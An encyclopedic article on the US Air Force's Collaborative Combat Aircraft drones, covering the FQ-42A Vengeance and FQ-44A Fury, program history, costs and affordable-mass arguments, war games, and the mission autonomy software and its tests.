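# The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and human control of autonomous weapons

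## What Collaborative Combat Aircraft are and how the program developed

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies combat missions with crewed fighters and carries out tasks a human gives it. The US Air Force buys CCAs in rounds called increments, each with its own requirements, competition and aircraft. In Increment 1, General Atomics, which has made military drones for three decades, developed the FQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril, a defense technology company founded in 2017, developed the FQ-44A Fury. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026, and prototypes of both aircraft fired their first missiles in the second half of that year.

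The Air Force wants CCAs to add numbers in a war against an opponent such as China and to reduce the risk to crewed aircraft. According to Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, the first fleet will mainly carry out air-to-air combat and will also extend the sensor reach of the fighters it accompanies. *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives a longer list of tasks that includes strikes, reconnaissance and jamming.

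The definition partly fits some older aircraft, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, the propeller-driven drone that the Air Force flew over Iraq and Afghanistan. A pilot and a sensor operator control the Reaper from a ground station over a satellite link. It has an autopilot and can take off and land automatically, so the difference from a CCA is partly one of degree. But a CCA has software for both flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, and mission autonomy, which turns a human's order into tactics, such as where to fly, where to search and how to position for a shot. Because nobody steers the aircraft, a CCA unit should need fewer people. An Air Force spokesperson quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won’t Be ‘Schoolhouse’* expected the first such unit to need "an order of magnitude" fewer than a traditional squadron of remotely piloted aircraft.

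A cruise missile also flies itself, but toward a target that someone has picked, usually before launch, and it destroys itself on arrival. A CCA takes off from a runway, carries missiles, accepts new orders in flight and returns. The distinction is a little less clear for cheaper aircraft, because the Air Force wants CCAs to be attritable, meaning reusable but cheap enough that commanders can accept losing some.

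Unlike a crewed fighter, a CCA has no cockpit or ejection seat, and no pilot is killed or needs rescue if an enemy shoots it down. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, Air Force policy leaves the decision to shoot to a human operator somewhere else, so a CCA needs a human's order before it fires a missile.

### A mission from the pilot's seat

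No CCA has flown in combat, but tests in 2026 give a fair idea of how a mission would run. In an April exercise at Edwards Air Force Base, California, operators used a ruggedized laptop to upload the mission plan and start the taxi and takeoff, which the aircraft performed autonomously. They could send it new orders in flight from the same laptop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*.

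Once the CCA joins its fighter, the pilot takes over assigning its tasks, and the drone's software works out how to fly them. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, the prototype of Anduril's aircraft, and its software carried them out as a series of maneuvers and simulated combat tasks, according to D'Urso (2026), *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. An earlier demonstration with an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet that stands in for a CCA, better illustrates what such directives contain. The F-22 pilot used a cockpit interface and a tactical data link to order particular maneuvers, move waypoints, set up a combat air patrol (a holding pattern from which fighters guard an area of airspace) and engage an airborne threat, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI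 and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*.

According to Anduril, in its July 2026 missile test the company's Lattice software received a target track, a continuously updated estimate of where a target is and where it is heading. An operator then told the aircraft to engage, and it fired. The target was beyond line of sight, so the operator approved the shot based on data, without seeing the target.

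These demonstrations took place on separate flights. The combat tasks in October were simulated. The July missile was real, but no fighter pilot had yet directed a CCA in flight, so the operator was presumably on the ground.

### Predecessors

The older name for the idea is "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed fighter and follows its lead. In the United States, the Air Force Research Laboratory did most of the early work. It paid the drone maker Kratos to develop the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a small jet that launches from a rail with rocket boosters and lands by parachute. The Valkyrie first flew in March 2019. The laboratory wanted to find out how capable a low-cost jet could be without the long service life and safety margins that a crewed aircraft needs.

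Skyborg, another program at the same laboratory, developed autonomy software that could run on different drones. In 2021 its engineers flew the software first on a Kratos UTAP-22 Mako and then on an MQ-20. The Air Force has kept software separate from aircraft, and now buys CCA aircraft and CCA mission autonomy under different contracts, an approach it calls "software sold separately".

The third ancestor is an airframe, the XQ-67A, which General Atomics built for the laboratory as a sensor-carrying drone. It first flew in February 2024 and tested what the company and the laboratory call a "genus/species" concept, in which the manufacturer can build different aircraft for different jobs around one common core, or chassis. General Atomics' *U.S Air Force Awards GA-ASI Production Contract for FQ-42A CCA* (2026) describes the XQ-67A as a flying prototype for the FQ-42A. Anduril's aircraft has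 a separate origin. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) notes that Anduril's design began as an uncrewed adversary, a drone for pilots to train against. Anduril acquired the design in 2023 when it bought a small company called Blue Force Technologies.

Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to January 2025, turned the experiments into a program. In 2022 he set out seven Operational Imperatives, problems the service had to solve to keep pace with China, ranging from making satellites resilient to defending forward air bases. One concerned Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD), the plan to succeed the F-22. Kendall defined NGAD as a family of systems rather than a single airplane, with uncrewed aircraft supporting a new crewed fighter. The uncrewed aircraft became the CCAs, and the Air Force requested dedicated funding for them in its fiscal 2024 budget.

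### The pause and the F-47

CCAs started out as companions for a fighter that did not exist yet. That fighter's future became uncertain in the summer of 2024, when Kendall paused the choice of a contractor because the aircraft looked too expensive and Air Force leaders were no longer sure the design was right. CCAs were one reason for their doubts. If cheap drones could carry the missiles and go first into danger, perhaps the crewed aircraft could be smaller and less capable. Kendall later suggested a cheaper fighter whose main job would be to manage the drones. He left the decision to the next administration, and in March 2025 President Trump announced that Boeing would build the fighter as the F-47.

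The Air Force had picked the two companies for Increment 1 of the CCA program a few months before the pause, and their work continued through it. The F-47 is still on the list of aircraft that CCAs are to fly with, but D'Urso reports that the "threshold platform", the one the Air Force must integrate first, is the F-22. The F-16, F-35A, F-15E and F-15EX are under consideration. The first CCAs therefore do not depend on the schedule of a new crewed fighter, but their first partner is an aircraft designed in the 1980s and 1990s, long before anyone planned for its pilot to direct other aircraft from the cockpit.

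### The Increment 1 competition

Five companies bid: Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to continue designing, building and testing their aircraft. The three losing bidders were major firms. Lockheed Martin makes the F-35, Boeing the F-15, and Northrop Grumman the B-21 bomber.

The Air Force seems to have been willing to choose a company that had never put a combat jet into production over three that had. Anduril says its win is the first by a new company in a fighter program since the 1970s, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026). That claim depends on counting an uncrewed wingman as a fighter, and it describes only one of the two winners. The other, General Atomics, has been flying uncrewed jets since 2008. The older firms did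 not lose for good. Boeing won the F-47 contract eleven months after it was passed over, and in January 2026 the Air Force designated Northrop Grumman's Talon drone YFQ-48A and called it a "strong contender" for a later increment.

In the designations YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, Y marks a prototype (as X marks an experimental aircraft), F stands for fighter and Q for an uncrewed aircraft. General Atomics calls the pairing of F and Q novel; the M in MQ-9 stands for multi-mission. The aircraft lose the Y in production, but news reports still use it for the prototypes that do much of the test flying. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink first used the newer names "Vengeance" and "Fury" in a speech on 14 September 2026, according to Stassis (2026) in *Vengeance and Fury*. Until then, the General Atomics aircraft had been called Dark Merlin.

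| | FQ-42A Vengeance | FQ-44A Fury |
|---|---|---|
| Company | General Atomics | Anduril |
| Origin | The company's Gambit family and the XQ-67A | A drone for training pilots against an uncrewed adversary |
| First flight of prototype | 27 August 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
| Weapons | Internal bay, plus external stores | External only, with one hardpoint under each wing |
| First AIM-120 shot | November 2026 | July 2026 |
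| Known performance | Stealthy design features; few figures public | Anduril claims worldwide ferry range and short-field takeoff and landing; few figures public |

Few performance figures are public. A chart that Gen. David Allvin, then Air Force chief of staff, published in May 2025 gave both types a combat radius (how far an aircraft can go, fight and still get back) of more than 700 nautical miles. Anduril says the FQ-44's radius "significantly exceeds" that of current crewed fighters. The same chart gave the F-35A a radius of 670 nautical miles, but because it gave only a minimum for the FQ-44, it doesn't show how large the difference is.

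The Vengeance carries its missiles in an internal bay, which keeps its radar signature low until the doors open. Missiles carried under a wing reflect radar. Rogoway thinks the bay could be a large selling point at the leading edge of a fight, where the Air Force intends to send both the Vengeance and Anduril's Fury. The Fury has no internal bay. Whether this puts it at much of a disadvantage in combat depends on how stealthy each aircraft is otherwise, which the Air Force has not published.

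### Production contracts and the first missile shots

The Air Force made its production decision on 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs fighter purchasing for the Air Force, told reporters that the service had asked all five original bidders to compete again. Anduril and General Atomics, the winners in 2024, won again, and Helfrich cited schedule, cost and performance. Their designs had changed since 2024 but were "fundamentally the same aircraft". It is hard to know how open the second round was. The two companies had already spent two years on Air Force contracts and had prototypes flying, and a rival would have had to beat them on schedule without either advantage.

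The contracts cover final development and manufacture for the first three production lots. The Air Force has not disclosed how it will split those lots, and Helfrich said that the numbers would depend partly on how well each company delivers. Over 150 aircraft are due by the end of the decade. However, Aviation Week reported that the Air Force expected to make the production award itself in fiscal 2027, once the budget became law. Anduril began production before that award, and its new plant in Ohio completed its first YFQ-44A on 27 July, according to Stassis (2026), in *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*.

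The weapons tests followed the same steps for both aircraft. Crews first flew them with inert missiles that stayed attached, to learn how the aircraft handled with the load, and then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon. The YFQ-44A fired first, launching an AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Accounts differ on whether the missile was live. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) describes a live munition and quotes Gen. Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, as saying the missile "was tracking the target". But an Air Force spokesperson called it inert in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). Both accounts can be true if the missile had a working motor and guidance but no explosive warhead, which is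 common in tests.

The YFQ-42A followed in November over the Navy's China Lake range in California. It was the first CCA to launch an AIM-120 from an internal bay, according to *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026). A bay launch is harder than an external launch because the doors have to open in fast-moving air and the missile has to fall clear before its motor lights.

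Both prototypes fired at a "digital target", a simulated one with no physical aircraft to hit. In December 2025, a Turkish Kizilelma and a Royal Australian Air Force Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat had gone further, each firing a missile at a real target drone. The American shots are good evidence that a human's order can travel through the aircraft to the weapon and that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly, but much weaker evidence that a CCA can find and destroy an enemy that is trying to hide.

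### The units that will fly them

The Air Force set up an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, to work out how to use CCAs before it has many of them. The unit began as a detachment in 2023 and became the equivalent of a full squadron in June 2025. According to AVweb's *U.S. Air Force Activates Experimental Operations Unit*, it tries out tactics in realistic simulations and then flies real aircraft to check the results.

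In April 2026 the unit ran the Edwards exercise with the YFQ-44A from start to finish, with its own people at the controls rather than engineers or test pilots. It operated from a mock forward base with little infrastructure. Anduril said "a handful" of maintainers with a few days of training kept the aircraft flying. This is the manufacturer's account of about a week of sorties, and it does not show how the aircraft would hold up over months of hard use. In July the unit took YFQ-44As to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to practice Agile Combat Employment, the Air Force's plan to scatter aircraft among many small bases so that an enemy cannot destroy them all at a few large ones.

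The exercises also reflect a different attitude to risk. In the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, Helfrich argued that an "85% solution" in service today is better than a perfect one that never arrives. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, wants to take CCAs to major exercises such as Red Flag as soon as possible, and expects other pilots to ask "why are the robots flying with us?"

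In May 2025 the Air Force named Beale Air Force Base, California, as its preferred location for the next unit, an Aircraft Readiness Unit, which is to keep CCAs ready to deploy anywhere in the world at short notice. The unit will not train fighter pilots, and it does not need to fly as often as a fighter squadron because CCAs have no onboard pilots who must fly constantly to keep their skills. Wilsbach, then the nominee for chief of staff, told Congress in October 2025 that CCAs would also get their own squadrons, and that the Air National Guard and Air Force Reserve could be considered for some of them (Losey, 2025, *US Air Force drone wingmen to get own squadrons, chief nominee says*).

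## Affordable mass and what the aircraft cost

The Air Force's main argument for buying CCAs goes by the name "affordable mass", the idea of gaining strength by fielding many cheaper aircraft alongside a few expensive ones. Laid out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. The Air Force has too few crewed fighters for a war with China, and they are too expensive to buy in the numbers it needs.
2. A CCA costs about a third as much as an F-35.
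3. Large numbers of CCAs make an enemy's defense harder, because each one is another aircraft to find, identify and shoot at.
4. So a force that mixes CCAs with crewed fighters wins more per dollar than a force of crewed fighters alone.

The shortage of fighters is the least disputed part of the argument for affordable mass. Gen. Mark Kelly, then head of Air Combat Command, said in 2021 that the existing fighter fleet "will not succeed" in plausible scenarios for a war over Taiwan, according to CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The Hudson Institute, a think tank, says that each new generation of crewed aircraft costs more to buy and maintain.

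The conclusion doesn't follow from those three claims alone, though. About $30 billion would buy 1,000 CCAs at $30 million each, or some 330 F-35s at $90 million each. The CCAs are the better purchase only if each one does enough useful work for its price and survives long enough to do it.

### Attritable and expendable

An expendable aircraft flies only once. An attritable aircraft can be reused, but its designers keep the price low by accepting a shorter service life and a higher chance of failure on each flight. In *Ready Player None?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, Sharp (2025) borrows a comparison with drinking cups, in which an expendable aircraft is a paper cup, an attritable one is a reusable plastic party cup, and an "exquisite" one is crystal. He places the CCA between the plastic and the crystal, as a sturdy tumbler.

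The Air Force has not used the word "attritable" consistently. Officials said in 2023 that the CCA was not "an attritable type of platform", although the service wanted a low price because it expected to lose some in battle. Sharp thinks the first aircraft may be closer to attritable than later ones, whatever the Air Force calls them. A commander might accept the loss of a $30 million aircraft to protect a pilot or destroy an important radar, but could not accept such a loss every day.

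CCAs were not part of Replicator, a Pentagon initiative announced in August 2023, because the Air Force did not regard them as attritable. Replicator aimed to produce thousands of attritable drones, ships and other autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The CCA program aims for far fewer, much larger aircraft on a longer schedule.

### Prices and quantities

The Air Force has classified the price of the Increment 1 aircraft. When it awarded the production contracts, Helfrich would say only that the price met or beat the goal of a third of an F-35's, which is roughly $30 million or less, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2023 the service gave a range of $20 million to $40 million, then lowered the top to $30 million. Industry experts later told Sharp that it was aiming for $10 million or less for the first batch. The service also opposed an attempt in Congress to write price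 limits into law. The public figures are therefore consistent with any price from $10 million to $30 million, a wide range for an argument that depends on price. They also leave out part of the cost of mission autonomy.

The planned quantities cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. The 150 or more due by the end of the decade are all Increment 1 aircraft. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that in September 2026 the Air Force set a target of at least 500 CCAs by 2032, along with another 500 new drones to succeed the MQ-9. The Air Force eventually wants about 1,000 CCAs of all types.

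The figure of 1,000 CCAs dates from March 2023, when Kendall assumed two for each of 200 new NGAD fighters and 300 F-35s. He called this a reasonable starting point and said the number could double or more. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) describes it as a planning assumption that the Air Force used to think about organization, training ranges and upkeep. The figure is based on the number of fighters the Air Force hoped to have, not on an estimate of how many CCAs would be enough to defeat China.

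Going from 150 aircraft in 2030 to 500 in 2032 would take about 175 a year. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anduril designed the production line at Arsenal-1, its Ohio factory, to build up to 150 Furies a year. General Atomics would add its own aircraft, so the two companies could in theory meet that rate. But Arsenal-1 had completed only one Fury by the end of July, and it took 126 days. At that pace, the factory would need about 50 aircraft in assembly at once to finish 150 a year, though the time should fall because a first aircraft is usually slow.

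### The budget

The Air Force's fiscal 2025 budget planned about $8.9 billion for CCA development over five years: $557 million in 2025, $495 million in 2026, $1.65 billion in 2027 and a little over $3 billion in each of 2028 and 2029. Congress has already provided more than planned for 2026. Defense Daily's *USAF Requests $5 Billion for F-47 In FY ’27, $1.5 Billion Increase* reports $151 million for that year in the regular budget and $677 million from a separate reconciliation law.

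Fiscal 2027 is the first year with money to buy CCAs in quantity. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million for purchases and another $150 million in advance for 2028, but its budget documents did not give a number of aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. If all of the $996.5 million went to aircraft, it would buy about 33 at $30 million each or about 100 at $10 million each. GovConWire's *GA-ASI, Anduril Awarded Air Force CCA Production Contracts* puts the total request, including development, at $2.37 billion, while the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts it at $2.58 billion. The higher figure includes spare parts, which may explain the difference.

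Congress has mostly supported the request. It authorizes defense programs in one bill and funds them in another. In the authorization bill, the House approved $2.44 billion in July 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee backed the full $2.58 billion. In the spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $2.54 billion, including $977 million for purchases, 2% less than the Air Force wanted. Neither bill had become law by early September. A print from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) shows that the Senate's spending bill was still a draft on 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

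The program will be harder to fund in later years. Buying 175 aircraft a year at $30 million each would cost about $5.3 billion, five times the 2027 purchase request, while the Air Force is also paying for other new aircraft. In November 2024 Kendall said of CCAs, the new fighter and a new tanker, "It's hard for me to see how we can afford any combination". Sharp worries that if money runs short, the Air Force and Congress will cut CCAs to save crewed aircraft, because the program is new and has no established group of defenders.

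### What a lost aircraft costs

Suppose that an enemy shoots down 10% of CCAs on each sortie (one flight by one aircraft) and 3.3% of F-35s. These rates are purely illustrative. The expected cost of losses per sortie is the price times the loss rate:

- CCA: $30 million × 10% = $3 million
- F-35: $90 million × 3.3% = $3 million

If an enemy shoots down CCAs three times as often as F-35s, the Air Force loses the same amount of money but no pilots. This is the strongest argument for affordable mass, but it is sensitive to the loss rates. If an F-35 stays further back and its loss rate is only 1%, its losses cost $0.9 million per sortie, and the CCA's loss rate has to stay below 3% for its losses to cost less. A 10% loss rate also uses up a fleet quickly. After ten sorties each, about 35 of 100 CCAs would be left, compared with about 71 of 100 F-35s lost at a third of that rate.

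The calculation also leaves out how much work each aircraft does. If a CCA does a third of an F-35's work per sortie, the Air Force needs three CCA sorties to match one by an F-35, and it loses $9 million instead of $3 million. At a third of the price and a third of the work, a CCA would have to survive as often as an F-35 to break even on losses. Nobody outside the Air Force knows the right fraction, and a single fraction may be the wrong measure, because a CCA can also do useful work that no commander would want to give to a piloted jet, such as flying ahead to draw fire.

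Missiles don't get cheaper either. A CCA fires the same AIM-120 as a crewed fighter, and any missiles still on board are lost when it goes down. The first CCAs have a combat radius similar to an F-35's, so they need bases or tankers about as close to the fight. *No Dominant Strategy for Air Dominance*, a companion study by Sharp that models sorties in a war over Taiwan, estimates that 500 CCAs, with at most 36 at each base, would need 14 bases to fly the most sorties near the island. CCAs that use runways would compete with crewed aircraft for space, and all CCAs would need fuel, missiles and maintenance crews within reach of Chinese missiles.

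No official estimate of upkeep costs is public, so Sharp surveyed 38 experts from the Pentagon, industry and think tanks in January 2025 and used their answers to model a fleet of 1,000 CCAs, each with a ten-year life. Even at $9 million per aircraft, the fleet's lifetime cost came to between $35 billion and $55 billion, or four to six times the purchase price. That figure includes development but not replacements for aircraft lost in combat or training. However, the cost in Sharp's most expensive scenario was still only 9% of the lifetime cost of the whole F-35 program. The Air Force also expects to save on maintenance by doing much of the training in simulators, so that CCAs fly less. That seems plausible, but nobody has yet run a CCA fleet for long enough to check.

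Sharp cites the AQM-34 Lightning Bug, a reconnaissance drone that the Air Force flew over Vietnam, as a warning. Parachute landings damaged too many of the drones, so helicopters began catching them in midair. The catches succeeded 96.7% of the time, but by one estimate they accounted for half of the drone's operating cost. By another estimate, moving 36 Lightning Bugs took nearly as much airlift as moving 72 F-4 fighters.

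### War games

Much of the public evidence that CCAs would complicate China's defense comes from the Mitchell Institute, a think tank of the Air & Space Forces Association, which promotes the Air Force and Space Force. In the institute's July 2023 war game, three teams on the American side used CCAs as sensors, decoys, jammers and missile carriers against China's air defenses, according to Defense One's *Robot wingmen vs. China* (2024). The drones in the game cost $2 million to $40 million each, according to a summary by the Royal Australian Air Force.

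The teams used many cheap, expendable CCAs in the first few days and relied more on recoverable ones as the campaign went on. They placed the expendable drones in advance at scattered sites in the Philippines and Japan's Ryukyu Islands, where rockets could launch them without a runway, according to a passage of the institute's report reproduced in Isegoria's *It will not be feasible to match China fighter for fighter*. Participants said the CCAs led China to use up many missiles, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War* reported.

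This is reasonable evidence that experienced planners would find good uses for large numbers of cheap drones. It is weaker evidence for the FQ-42 and FQ-44, which need runways and may cost several times as much as the drones the teams sacrificed first. The result also depends on how the organizers expected China to react. Sharp points out that if Chinese forces learned to tell CCAs from crewed aircraft at long range, they could save their missiles for the crewed ones.

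In its war game, the Mitchell Institute found CCAs extremely valuable as long as they were "additive" to the crewed aircraft the Air Force already planned to buy. But affordable mass is a claim about value per dollar, and with a fixed budget, money for CCAs has to come from something else. A later Mitchell game came closer to testing that trade-off. Its players compared the force the Air Force is on course to have in ten years with one that had fewer fighters in total but more CCAs and bombers, plus F-47s. They unanimously preferred the second, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*. However, the two forces differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of the preference was due to the CCAs.

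The institute also has ties to companies that sell these aircraft. Executives from Kratos and General Atomics spoke at the launch of *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024), the report on the 2023 game. Industry partners were also among the more than 60 participants in a July 2024 exercise on CCA logistics (Mitchell Institute, 2024). Some of this is hard to avoid, since these companies know a lot about the aircraft, but it is still a reason to want a group with no connection to the Air Force or its suppliers to reproduce the result.

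### Cost growth, delays and Increment 2

American weapons programs have a poor record on time and cost. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Of 40 programs that entered a faster track between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technology. GAO did not assess CCAs individually, so these figures give only a sense of what usually happens.

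The Navy's MQ-25, an uncrewed carrier-based tanker, shows that removing the pilot does not guarantee a low price. The Pentagon's 2026 estimate was $255.8 million per aircraft, including development, and the Navy expects it to enter service in 2029, four years late, according to Legis1. A carrier tanker bought in small numbers is a harder project than a CCA, though, and the CCA program has so far run ahead of schedule. Sharp expects any unpleasant surprises to come from software and logistics, whose costs are least understood.

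Increment 2 will test whether the Air Force can keep the price down. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported that preliminary work had started, that the Air Force planned to involve more than 20 companies, and that the aircraft could be more complicated and include stealth technology. Kendall said that month that Increment 2 should be better than Increment 1 without becoming "exquisite". Each improvement may be sensible by itself, but together they could make the aircraft too expensive to buy in large numbers, which is the problem CCAs were supposed to solve.

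### What Ukraine's drones show

The war in Ukraine is the most familiar example of cheap mass. Both sides use small drones that cost a few hundred dollars each, which operators steer into targets using a video feed. One $30 million CCA costs as much as 60,000 of these drones at $500 each. Their use in Ukraine has shown that cheap weapons in very large numbers can destroy expensive equipment, and that an army can use aircraft much as it uses ammunition.

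They are much weaker evidence for CCAs. Most of these drones fly a few tens of kilometers at most and carry a few kilograms of explosive. A CCA has to cross hundreds of miles of ocean, carry air-to-air missiles and survive against modern fighters, so it costs much more. Drones also haven't given either side control of the air over Ukraine. *A Revived Commitment to Control of the Air* (2025) treats the war as a sign of how hard that control has become to win, and recommends CCAs as part of a wider approach that includes hypersonic weapons. If anything, the war is better evidence for the cheap, expendable drones from the Mitchell game than for the aircraft the Air Force is buying.

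### Other buyers and builders

The US Navy has its own CCA program, and the Marine Corps and the Army are also taking up the idea, according to Defense.info's *An Update on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026). The Netherlands agreed in 2025 to join the US Air Force's effort. Australia's MQ-28 first flew in February 2021, four years before either American CCA, and by 2025 Boeing had a contract to build ten for development and testing. France, Germany and Spain planned recoverable and expendable drones to accompany a new fighter in the 2040s, while Britain, Italy and Japan planned uncrewed partners for another. China has shown the FH-97A, a loyal wingman prototype, and has experimented with pairing crewed aircraft with a stealthy drone. Sharp notes that China has long been good at fielding cheaper weapons in large numbers, so the United States may start at a disadvantage in a competition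 over affordable mass.

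## Mission autonomy and how far tests support it

A fighter pilot in combat cannot also steer two or three other jets, so CCAs add strength only if software can fly them well from a few short orders. Most of the doubt about that software concerns mission autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) describes mission autonomy as the "AI pilot" that governs the flight software. Drones have used flight autonomy, the older kind, for decades to take off, follow waypoints and land.

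### From order to missile

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants a CCA to guard a stretch of airspace and attack any enemy fighter that enters it. The companies have not published their full designs, but their descriptions and the tests so far suggest roughly this sequence:

1. **Command.** The pilot chooses a task and an area on a cockpit display, and a data link carries the order to the CCA.
2. **Plan.** Mission autonomy turns the order into a patrol route and, when an enemy appears, into an approach that gives the missile a good chance of hitting. Shield AI, one of the software companies, says its product can also reroute around no-fly zones and respond to unexpected conditions without human help, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026).
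3. **Safety limits.** Flight autonomy compares each turn or climb in the plan with what the airframe can stand and reduces it if necessary. On the YFQ-42A, commands have to be scaled with speed, as Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, reports.
4. **Maneuver.** Flight autonomy moves the control surfaces and throttle. Mission autonomy receives the new position and speed and adjusts the plan, so steps 2 to 4 repeat continuously.
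5. **Authorization.** Once the CCA is in position, a human approves the shot and the aircraft releases the missile.

The human acts at the first and last steps. In between, the software makes choices that affect what the human later has to approve, such as which aircraft to approach first. FlightGlobal lists targeting and the use of air-to-air weapons among the tasks of mission autonomy, so the software probably keeps making choices until the human gives approval.

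### A-GRA and software sold separately

If one company supplies both an aircraft and its software, the Air Force depends on that company for every later change, a problem usually called vendor lock. The Air Force's remedy is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for how mission autonomy connects to the rest of the aircraft. As a simplified example, if all CCAs use the same format for turn instructions and for fuel and position reports, a software company does not have to rewrite its program for each aircraft.

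Buying software separately should also make updates faster, since tactics can change in weeks but a new airframe takes years. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* says A-GRA will let the service revise tactics across the fleet quickly enough to stay ahead of an enemy.

There is fairly good evidence that the connection works. In February 2026, software from Collins Aerospace flew General Atomics' aircraft, and Shield AI's Hivemind flew Anduril's. *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* (Cranny-Evans, 2026) reports that the Hivemind tests included a midair switch to Anduril's own Lattice software.

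But a standard connection doesn't make a program work equally well on every aircraft. A tactic that suits a jet with an internal missile bay may be a poor choice for one that carries its missiles under the wings, so the Air Force still has to test each pairing of software and aircraft. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*, Jensen of the Experimental Operations Unit said of the software packages and aircraft that "they're not equal".

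### The software contest

In June 2026, when it ordered the aircraft, the Air Force also signed six-year software contracts with six vendors: Anduril, Collins, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Shield AI. It funded three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, for an initial six months, ending around mid-December. The Air Force will then keep two of the three, or perhaps only one, for another six months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It plans to choose a primary provider by summer 2027, and by then the software must be good enough for initial operational capability, when a unit can first use a system on real missions.

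According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, a vendor receives its full license fee only if the software meets operators' needs, judged partly by their feedback. The Air Force can also buy licenses from any of the six vendors at any time in the six years, so the winner in 2027 could still lose business to a rival. These terms give the companies a good reason to listen to pilots, but pilots can judge only what they see in exercises, and the software they find most comfortable may not be what would do best against China.

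Anduril's route into the contest is some evidence that the competition works. In Anduril's own account, *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software* by Prus, the company learned in mid-2025 that it had not made the next stage of prototyping, which went to Collins and Shield AI. It had already begun to rebuild its software, partly because it needed to explain better why the software took particular actions, and it sped up this work with its own money. The new version first flew on 24 February 2026 and won a place four months later. The result is a little awkward because Anduril builds the aircraft on which Shield AI, now its direct competitor, has been testing.

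The choice also matters to the Navy, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command, which, according to Aviation Week, have agreed to share a common baseline for autonomy, the reference architecture and the data link.

### Reinforcement learning and the dogfight tests

Engineers can write tactics as rules, or they can let a program find them through reinforcement learning. The program starts with nearly random actions in a simulator and receives a score for results such as getting behind an opponent or staying clear of the ground. An algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions with higher scores become more likely. After millions of simulated fights, the program may fly very well, but it has learned only from what the simulator contained and what the score rewarded.

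DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, publicly tested this approach in August 2020 in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which eight teams entered. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The conditions favored the software because it received its opponent's exact position and speed, which no real sensor provides, and both sides had only guns. It also won partly by shooting head-on at close range, which Air Force pilots may not do in training because of the risk of collision. Shield AI bought Heron in 2021, but it is unclear how much of Heron's work remains in Hivemind.

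DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program then moved the software into a real jet, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 the Air Force had modified so a computer could fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code. In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots on board could take over, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA did not say who won. Kendall rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while the software flew it against another F-16.

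These flights are strong evidence that learned software can fly a fighter through hard maneuvers close to another aircraft. They are weaker evidence of how CCAs will perform, because CCAs will probably fight mostly beyond visual range. At that range, the hard part is finding the enemy despite jamming and deceptive signals, and deciding which aircraft should approach and when.

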